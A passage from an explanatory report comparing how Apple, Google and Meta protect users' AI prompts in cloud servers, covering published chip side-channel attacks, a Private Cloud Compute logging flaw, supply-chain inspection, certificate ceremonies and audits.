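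Apple states that on Google Cloud it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks through privileged access, including side channels. Every attack in this section begins with someone who controls the hypervisor and sometimes the BIOS. Apple also attests the host's software, so a modified BIOS or hypervisor should fail the check before a phone sends any data. Phones using WhatsApp get no such evidence about the host.

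## Are Apple's and Google's own chips safer, or only less tested?

Since 2024, researchers have published more than a dozen attacks on AMD's and Intel's protections. On Apple's own servers, the best-documented flaw is in a setup program, not in a chip, and there is no known published attack on Google's TPU servers or the Titan chips inside them. Apple's and Google's designs may avoid weaknesses that AMD and Intel can't easily remove, or fewer flaws may have been published because hardly anyone outside Apple and Google can get hold of the hardware. Each explanation seems right for some parts of these machines.

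### What the in-house designs avoid

AMD and Intel have to protect a virtual machine from a host that still manages it. Mior relied on the host's control of the BIOS, Heckler on its control of interrupts and Heracles on its ability to move pages. Apple's own servers have no separate host, so these attacks can't be launched against them. This advantage is limited because an attacker who gained that much control over an Apple server could already reach Ana's data.

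The Secure Enclave's memory has a more solid advantage. According to Apple's platform security guide, newer chips store an authentication tag and a changing number with each block of that memory, and the Secure Enclave checks both when it reads the block. In the yes-or-no example, an attacker who put back the old YES would cause an error. AMD's and Intel's server chips lack this freshness guarantee, which should defeat attacks that discard writes, such as DDRop. The guide describes the changing number as an input to the tag, not to the encryption, so an observer might still see repeated ciphertexts and build a dictionary from them, as in TEE.fail.

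This protection covers only the Secure Enclave's small region. Ana's prompt is in the server's main memory, where Apple relies more on how it builds the chip. Apple mounts the memory of its M-series chips in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for the interposers that researchers used against AMD and Intel.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Interposers can defeat AMD's and Intel's memory protection | Tested on servers with removable memory modules |
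| The same circuit boards can't be plugged into Apple silicon | Follows from how Apple builds the package |
| Tapping memory inside a package is too difficult or expensive for most attackers | Inferred, with no known published test on Apple silicon |
| A successful tap would reveal readable prompts | Inferred, because Apple describes encryption only for the Secure Enclave's region |

The third claim deserves some caution, because the TEE.fail attack cost far less than earlier researchers had expected. Working inside a chip package is much harder than plugging in a board, but an attacker would also gain more, since tapping an AMD server's memory yields only encrypted data.

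### Attacks on Apple chips that anyone can buy

Apple doesn't sell its servers, but it sells closely related chips in iPhones and Macs, and researchers have found serious flaws in them.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a bug in the Boot ROM's USB code. It worked on iPhone and iPad chips from the A5 (2011) to the A11 (2017). An attacker connected a cable, put the device into a low-level recovery mode and ran code before the chip had checked any signatures. Apple couldn't fix the bug in these devices, because nobody can rewrite a Boot ROM.

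The Secure Enclave has its own Boot ROM, so checkm8 alone did not break into it. In 2020, the Chinese research group Pangu presented a flaw in that Boot ROM on chips from the same era. An attacker who already controlled the main processor during start-up could use the flaw to run code inside the Secure Enclave. The code couldn't read the UID, but it could make the encryption circuits use it.

Apple launched its servers in 2024, long after it had fixed the checkm8 flaw in new chips. A similar flaw in a server chip would be about as damaging as the extraction of Milan's signing secrets, and Apple could fix it completely only by retiring the chip. Outsiders took eight years to publish the checkm8 flaw, even though hundreds of millions of phones had it. A few years without a published flaw are therefore weak evidence that the Boot ROM is sound in a server chip that nobody can buy.

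More recent attacks exploit the shortcuts that make Apple's processors fast. One shortcut is a prefetcher that inspects data in memory. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher loads whatever is at that address into the cache in case the program needs it next. In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues used this to extract keys even from cryptographic programs that take the same steps whatever the key is. The attacker sends the program an input chosen so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if, for example, the next bit of the key is 1. The attacker then learns the bit by detecting whether the prefetcher changed the cache. *GoFetch* reports that the method worked on four cryptographic implementations, including two designed to resist quantum computers.

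Two attacks published in 2025 exploit guesses made by Apple processors. *SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom) showed that some of these processors predict which address a program will read next. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues) found that newer ones also predict the value that memory will return. The processor works from its guess while it waits for the real answer, and discards the results if the guess was wrong, but the discarded work may already have left traces in the cache that reveal other data. An attacker could exploit this from a web page.

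The newest research is more relevant to AI services. The main processor and the GPU in Apple's M-series chips share a large cache. *EXAM* (2025) measured how much of that cache other programs were using, which was enough to identify websites and spy on what a screen displayed. *SLAC* (2026) observes individual parts of the cache while the GPU works, and an attacker would need this level of detail to recover an AI model's inputs. Its targets include models that people run on their own Macs for privacy.

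An Apple server that runs only approved code blocks the usual starting point for most of these attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Could this arise on one of Apple's own servers? |
|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | A cable and an affected chip | Not with this flaw, but a similar one could be used by someone with access to the machine |
| Pangu's Secure Enclave flaw | Control of the main processor during start-up, and an affected chip | Not with this flaw, and a similar one would first require a break-in |
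| GoFetch | A program on the same chip, and a way to send inputs to the victim program | Only after a break-in |
| SLAP and FLOP | Code of the attacker's choice, such as a script in a web page | Only after a break-in, or if an approved program ran scripts from outside |
| EXAM and SLAC | A program on the main processor while the victim uses the shared cache | Only after a break-in |

According to Schneier's *Hardware Vulnerability in Apple's M-Series Chips*, GoFetch needs only the privileges of an ordinary app, not administrator rights. That requirement is easy to meet on Ana's Mac, because she installs apps all the time. On a server, the trust caches should stop the attacker's program from starting.

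However, an intruder may not need to start a new program if they can hijack the approved one that first processes requests. Apple gives that program its own memory space, so the intruder shouldn't be able to read other people's prompts directly. But separate memory spaces can still share a cache, and an attack like SLAC might reveal what the GPU was processing for someone else. This would be difficult, because the intruder would need precise timing and enough control over the hijacked program to run the measurements. Apple's private keys for decrypting requests would be even harder to reach, because the Secure Enclave protects them on a separate processor, and these cache and prediction attacks targeted the main processor and the GPU.

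Apple's newer AI agents could change one entry in the table. A trust cache approves compiled programs, but an approved program might load a script as ordinary data and run it. If an agent ran scripts from a user or a website on a server that handles other people's requests, attacks such as SLAP and FLOP might no longer require breaking into the server first.

### CVE-2026-20685

On July 31, 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a way to send information about AI requests out of a Private Cloud Compute server without changing its attestation. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that the security firm's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found the flaw. He used Apple's research kit, and Apple paid him $150,000.

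The flaw was in darwin-init, the first program to run once the kernel has started. It fetches the server's configuration, then downloads and installs the signed packages that contain the rest of the system, all with full administrator rights. A package can arrive as an archive, a single file that stores many others and their names. For one type of archive, darwin-init added each file's name to the path of the destination folder without checking the name. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder," so a name with enough of them could put a file outside the destination folder.

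Two other checks could have prevented this. One was a function meant to validate the package configuration, but it was empty in Apple's published source code. The other compared each package with an expected hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave the hash out.

The archive also had to contain a valid package, because a server that fails to install one never finishes starting. Selmanaj combined a valid package with a file that ended up elsewhere on the server's data volume. After installing everything, darwin-init restarts the server's programs, and the extra file survived this. A full restart should have made the file unreadable, because the volume's keys would have changed.

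The extra file contained settings for splunkloggingd, the program that Apple uses to filter the logs that leave a server. That program starts whenever it finds such a file, and these settings directed the logs to Selmanaj's own machine. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists what he received during test requests:

- the app that made the request and the type of task
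- request identifiers and data for grouping devices
- the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer
- response times and other details of the model's operation

Token counts show roughly how long a prompt was, and the identifiers might help someone link requests. Comments in Apple's code marked some of these fields as unsuitable for public logs. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the text of prompts and answers did not leak. This automated news summary isn't strong evidence, but its claim is consistent with the fields listed.

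The server's attestation looked normal because every program on it was still the approved one. The Secure Enclave signs hashes of the programs and packages, but Selmanaj had changed only a settings file on the data volume, which those hashes don't appear to cover. This changed how an approved program behaved, whereas the flaw in Meta's unmeasured configuration file allowed unapproved code to run. The data volume changes while the server runs, so Apple can't check the whole volume against a fixed hash. Apple could measure the settings that affect privacy, or stop programs from accepting those settings from the data volume.

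MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a May 18 entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, includes Apple's description of the flaw. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3 by improving how the software validates paths. The entry doesn't mention any change to what the attestation covers. If the coverage hasn't changed, another flaw that let someone write to the data volume could also have effects that attestation wouldn't detect.

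Apple and Selmanaj describe the flaw's severity differently. In its entry, Apple says only that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information." Selmanaj emphasizes that an attacker could write files with full administrator rights, and concludes that the flaw compromised the service's privacy and security guarantees.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assigned the severity score of 6.5 out of 10 that news reports attribute to Apple. It rated the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as "none," which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who can write files as an administrator. If the integrity rating were also high, the standard formula would give 8.1.

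The reward equals the maximum in Apple's published table for reaching users' data from a privileged network position, which suggests that Apple took the flaw more seriously than its short description implies. Apple is right to mention that position, because an ordinary user couldn't have exploited the flaw by sending a request, but the service is supposed to keep insiders out too. Selmanaj tested only the research kit, so his work doesn't establish how easily an insider could have supplied the necessary configuration to a live server.

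The discovery also supports the idea that Apple's hardware is less tested. Apple gave researchers its server software, and one of them found a serious mistake in it, but the research kit offers no comparable way to test the physical Secure Enclave.

### Google's TPUs and Titan chips

Outsiders can examine even less of Google's system. Customers can rent cloud TPUs and run programs on them, but they can't open the server or examine the hardened platform that Private AI Compute uses. NCC Group (2025) spent 20 person-days assessing the library and code that handle attestation and encryption for the frontend servers, but did not examine the hardened platform in detail. Such a review can find mistakes in the software around a TPU, but not a flaw in the chip.

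Researchers have found weaknesses in related Google chips that they could buy. In 2022, the security firm Quarkslab ran its own code on the Titan M, the security chip in some Pixel phones. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University worked out the structure of neural networks by measuring electromagnetic signals from the chip running them, an Edge TPU, which Google sold for use in other devices. The chips in Google's data centers are different, so these attacks may not work on them. But the attacks make it harder to believe that the data center chips have a clean record simply because Google designed them.

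A simple calculation shows how little a clean record means without access. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chip has a serious flaw. If researchers can buy the chip, assume that they have an 80% chance of finding and publishing the flaw within a few years. If they can't, assume that the chance is 5%. The probability that the chip is flawed even though nobody has published anything is

P(flaw | no attack) = 0.5 × (1 - f) / (0.5 × (1 - f) + 0.5)

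where f is the chance of finding a flaw that exists. For the chip that researchers can buy, the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. For the other chip, it falls only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them: the less access researchers have, the less their silence reveals.

AMD's long list of flaws is also less damning than it looks, because it partly reflects years of outside testing, and AMD has repaired many of them. TPUs could get more outside testing if Google lets selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers, as it plans to. However, Google's contracts might not let those customers open the hardware or publish what they find.

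## How is the hardware checked between the factory and the data center?

Attestation covers the chip that signs the report and the software the chip has measured, but not the rest of the server. If someone solders a recording circuit to the board during shipping, every hash in the report stays the same. A replacement network card with a hidden function may not change the report either, and a genuine processor in an attacker's building can sign the same statement as one in a guarded data center. To rule these out, someone has to inspect the hardware and track where it has been. Ana's phone can't do this, so she depends on the operator.

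NIST, the US agency for technical standards, counts counterfeiting, theft, tampering and the insertion of unexpected hardware among the risks of global supply chains. It warns that most organizations' security processes consider only the visible state of their devices. A company may never notice an extra component in a new server that works perfectly.

### From the factory to the data center

Of the three companies, Apple describes its checks in the most detail. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch, which should show whether anyone has opened the case. The images give inspectors a record of what was inside when the case closed.

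When the server reaches the data center, Apple examines it again before accepting it into the service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Using several sources makes a replaced part harder to hide, because even if someone could edit one database to match the new part, they would have to change the other records too.

According to Apple's published report on these controls, the aim is to confirm that each server arrives exactly as it left the factory. This is a good test for tampering in transit but a weaker one for earlier tampering. If a supplier delivered a doctored component before Apple took its images, the component would look the same on arrival. An image of the outside of a chip also can't show changes to the circuits inside.

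Apple also requires a chain of custody, a record of who had the hardware at every stage of each server's life. Repairs are a hard case because a technician has to open the sealed server to replace a failed part.

Apple doesn't claim that these checks stop every attack. It wants them to make tampering with many servers too expensive and too easy to discover, while target diffusion limits what an attacker gains from a few. Suppose Apple's inspection were poor and caught each tampered server with a chance of only 5%. An attacker who tampered with one server in a fleet of 1,000 would probably succeed, but would receive only 0.1% of requests and couldn't choose whose. To receive 10%, the attacker would have to tamper with 100 servers, and the chance that all of them passed would be

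0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that Apple's chance of catching one server doesn't depend on whether it caught the others. If an attacker found a modification that the inspection always missed, all 100 servers would pass.

### The certificate ceremony

A server that passes inspection still can't receive requests, because Ana's phone sends data only to servers with a certificate from Apple. Apple issues the certificates in what it calls a ceremony, a scripted procedure that several people carry out together:

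1. Members of three separate Apple teams take part. Apple can't issue certificates without this quorum.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, a program that automates most of the work. One ceremony may cover thousands of servers.
3. The toolkit runs five validation checks on each server, and a server has to pass all five.
4. Each server that passes gets a signing request.
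5. An offline certificate authority signs the requests, using keys in hardware security modules, which are devices built to keep keys from leaving them.

Apple requires the checks to establish that each server has an appropriate chain of custody, contains authentic and untampered Apple silicon, and has a specification and configuration that meet Apple's published policies. The toolkit also collects each server's software measurements and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log.

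Because the certificate authority is offline, an intruder on Apple's network can't request a certificate from it. A dishonest employee would have to enlist or deceive people on two other teams. The toolkit also checks that the hardware security modules haven't issued any certificates outside a ceremony. This helps guard against a false certificate for a key that isn't in any Secure Enclave.

The toolkit is a possible weak point, since a mistake in one check could let thousands of bad servers through. Apple therefore built it so that people can repeat its checks. They can run a single check on a single server, see which internal web addresses the toolkit queried and read the complete responses. An auditor can then make the same queries by hand.

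But all three teams work for Apple, so the ceremony offers little protection if the company itself decides to subvert it. The outside observer could notice if the teams departed from the script, but might not recognize a false record in one of the databases the toolkit uses.

### What the auditor examined

Ernst & Young's favorable opinion of June 2026 is the best outside evidence about this process, because an auditor has to test controls, not just read about them. But the public report contains only the conclusion and Apple's description of the system, so readers can't tell which ceremonies the auditor watched or how many servers it sampled.

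Apple chose three of the audit standard's five categories: security, processing integrity and confidentiality. It left out availability and privacy. Omitting privacy is not very alarming because the audit covers how Apple prepares servers, not how it handles people's requests, but it does mean the report can't be cited as an audit of the service's privacy.

Ernst & Young also says that any such audit has limits, because controls can fail through flaws in a manufacturer's design, a breakdown at a supplier, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means. These are among the main threats to a hardware root of trust.

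The report doesn't appear to cover the servers in Google's data centers. The audit period ended on April 30, 2026, more than five weeks before Apple announced those servers, and Apple's system description mentions only Apple silicon.

Apple publishes these reports every quarter, each covering the preceding 12 months. In July 2026, it listed four. The earliest, Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025), covers the year to July 31, 2025. Together the four cover 21 months, and each overlaps the previous one by nine months. A lapse would therefore fall within up to four successive audit periods, which gives the auditor several chances to find it.

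Anyone can download the reports, but the June report is intended for Apple, members of Apple's program for security researchers, and business customers. Everyone else must agree not to rely on it. If Ana read that the controls worked and they hadn't, she would have no claim against the auditor.

### Servers in other companies' buildings

Some of the Apple servers that process people's requests are in facilities that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. These firms guard the servers, but Ernst & Young did not test how well they do it. The certificate authority is in Apple's own data centers, so the firms don't guard the signing keys.

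Apple's report instead lists the controls that it expects from them:

- An authorized person approves access to the building.
- The firm removes access within 24 hours of deactivating someone's employee or vendor record.
- Staff review the list of people with access every quarter.
- Electronic locks and cameras cover the entrances to server areas, and the firm normally keeps the images for 90 days.

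Apple obtains and reviews each firm's own audit report once a year. This is a common way to supervise a contractor, but it adds another layer of trust because Ernst & Young relies on Apple's assumptions about the firms, and Apple relies on the firms' auditors.

The time limits also leave gaps. A dismissed technician might keep a working badge for up to a day, and DDRop takes only a few minutes at the server. If Apple discovered tampering four months later, the firm might already have deleted the images. These gaps would be more serious for AMD or Intel servers, which have memory slots that accept an interposer. On Apple's servers, an intruder would have to get past the seal and the tamper switch, then work inside the chip package.

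### Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware

In Google's data centers, Apple depends on servers it didn't design. To reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, Apple keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. Apple can add entries to the ledger but can't change or delete old ones without detection.

The ledger could serve as the list of approved chips, which would make a stolen attestation key much less useful. A key from someone else's Xeon would fail the lookup, so an attacker would need a key from a chip in Apple's part of Google's fleet, which is in a guarded building.

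The ledger also restricts Google. If Titan is one of the two roots of trust, Google could in principle produce Titan's evidence for any machine it chose, but that machine would still have to be listed in a ledger that Apple controls.

However, a ledger protects Ana only if it is checked before her phone sends the data. Apple has not said whether phones check it, whether an Apple system does so for them, or whether it is only for investigations afterwards. In the last case, it could help expose an attack, but too late to protect her request.

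Even a ledger lookup done promptly wouldn't detect an interposer on an enrolled server, because the processor's identity would still match. The ledger also can't show whether a server already had an added circuit when Apple enrolled it. Finding one would take an inspection, and Apple's announcement doesn't describe any for these machines.

If Google scrapped an enrolled server, Apple would have to add a second entry to withdraw the machine, because nobody can delete the original. Otherwise someone could buy the old processor, extract its key and pass the lookup.

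### Titan keys and Google's data centers

Google gives its servers their identities at the factory by putting keys in their Titan chips. Intel's and AMD's certificates identify products that anyone can buy, whereas a server with a valid Titan key should be one that Google built. Google can therefore recognize its own machines without a separate ceremony at the data center. The scheme depends on the security of the factory that installs the keys.

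Google wrote in its 2025 technical brief that its infrastructure ensures that a machine's hardware and software are both authorized for Private AI Compute. Google's systems decide this internally, so in the 2025 design Ana's phone couldn't check for itself whether a machine belonged to the fleet.

A Titan key identifies the Titan chip, not every part around it. If someone replaced a network card, the key would still work. The server's IOMMU should limit the damage by restricting which memory the card can read. The card could still record traffic passing through it, but Google encrypts the connections between its protected servers.

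Google relies on building security to keep attackers from physically reaching its machines, and its brief describes several layers of protection at its data centers worldwide. Armed guards and biometric checks make a break-in by a stranger very unlikely, but they offer less protection against a technician whose job is to open servers. The brief doesn't describe imaging, seals or an outside observer like Apple's. Google may use similar checks, but it gives users no evidence of them.

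### Which chips does WhatsApp accept?

In its white paper, Meta names supply-chain compromise as a threat. A vendor might deliver components that undermine the TEE, or a dishonest vendor employee might use the vendor's signing keys to install malicious updates. Meta also considers the risk that someone might present a previously compromised server as legitimate.

Meta's physical protections are encryption of all the memory that its virtual machines use and what it calls "industry standard physical security controls" in its data centers. Meta doesn't say what those controls are, and it doesn't list inspecting servers on arrival or sealing them.

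Hess and colleagues found that Meta enrolls its servers by "trust on first use." Meta records a processor's identity when the server first joins the system, so it can later detect an unexpected change. If someone swapped or compromised the processor before that first contact, Meta would record the bad chip as genuine. Apple's process tries to close this gap by comparing the server with records from the factory.

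Meta's entries in Cloudflare's log of authorized machines are hashes of the processors' AMD certificates. Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta submitted the certificate, but Cloudflare doesn't visit the data center to check that the chip is there. Meta could log a processor that was in another building or that someone had already attacked.

The white paper doesn't make clear whether phones reject processors that aren't in the log. The WhatsApp app contains no list of approved chips, but it may not need one, because it has Cloudflare's public key. A server could send Cloudflare's signed proof for its chip along with the proofs for its software. The phone checks every proof its policy requires, but Meta doesn't specify whether that includes one for the chip.

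Meta says its virtual machines load their platform's certificates only after verifying them against the log. This could catch a misconfigured server, but it can't stop an attacker with a stolen key, because the attacker's laptop doesn't have to run Meta's software. To stop that attacker, the phone would have to make the check, or the orchestrator would have to make it when connecting to a predictor.

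A user can investigate afterwards by exporting WhatsApp's record of their requests. A researcher could compare the AMD certificates in that record with the log, and a certificate missing from the log would be strong evidence of a problem. The feature is off by default, and it can't recover data that has already leaked.

Hess and colleagues proposed a stronger system. Physical security was outside their main review, so they didn't test it, but they explained how it could work:

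- Security staff and outside reviewers would inspect each server on arrival. The staff would watch the installation, then apply seals with serial numbers that only they knew.
- Meta would give the server a certificate with the processor's serial number. The phone would compare it with the number in AMD's certificate, because an attacker with a stolen key could write any number in the attestation report.
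- The server would keep the private key for Meta's certificate only in memory. Opening the enclosure would cut the power and destroy the key.
- Meta's certificate would last about a day, and the certificate for a user's connection about an hour.

Opening a server to install an interposer would then remove it from the service, and Meta would have to investigate before issuing a new certificate. Meta itself could still issue a certificate dishonestly, so the reviewers also wanted a public log of these certificates and outside checks of the seals.

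They recommended using only AMD's Zen 4 generation or newer, because researchers had published cheap attacks that extract keys from older chips by disturbing their voltage. They also advised Meta to keep using a separate signing key for each processor. AMD also offers cloud companies a key that isn't specific to one chip. An insider who extracted that key from a single processor could sign reports without revealing which processor the key came from, and the theft would not show up in a log of chips.

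### Who verifies each measure

| Service | Measure | Who verifies it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on Apple silicon | Imaging, seals and inspection on arrival | Several Apple teams, with an outside observer | Only through the auditor's general conclusion |
| Apple on Apple silicon | Certificate ceremony | Three Apple teams and the toolkit; Ernst & Young audits the controls | Only through the audit reports |
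| Apple on Apple silicon | Certificate for each server | The user's phone | Yes, but a valid certificate doesn't prove that the inspection was sound |
| Apple on Apple silicon | Physical security at co-location firms | The firms and their auditors; Apple reviews their reports | Not through Apple's audit, which excludes it |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Ledger of hardware | Apple; whether phones check it is unknown | Unclear until Apple explains how to access the ledger |
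| Google | Factory-installed Titan keys | Google's internal systems | Not in the 2025 design |
| Google | Data-center security | Google | Not from the technical brief, which only describes it |
| Meta | Encrypted memory | AMD's processor, whose report the phone checks | Partly: the report shows that SEV-SNP is on, but can't reveal an interposer |
| Meta | Log of authorized chips | Meta submits the entries and Cloudflare signs them; whether phones require an entry is unclear | Partly: a researcher can compare certificates with the log, but can't confirm where a chip is |
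| Meta | Data-center security | Meta | No |
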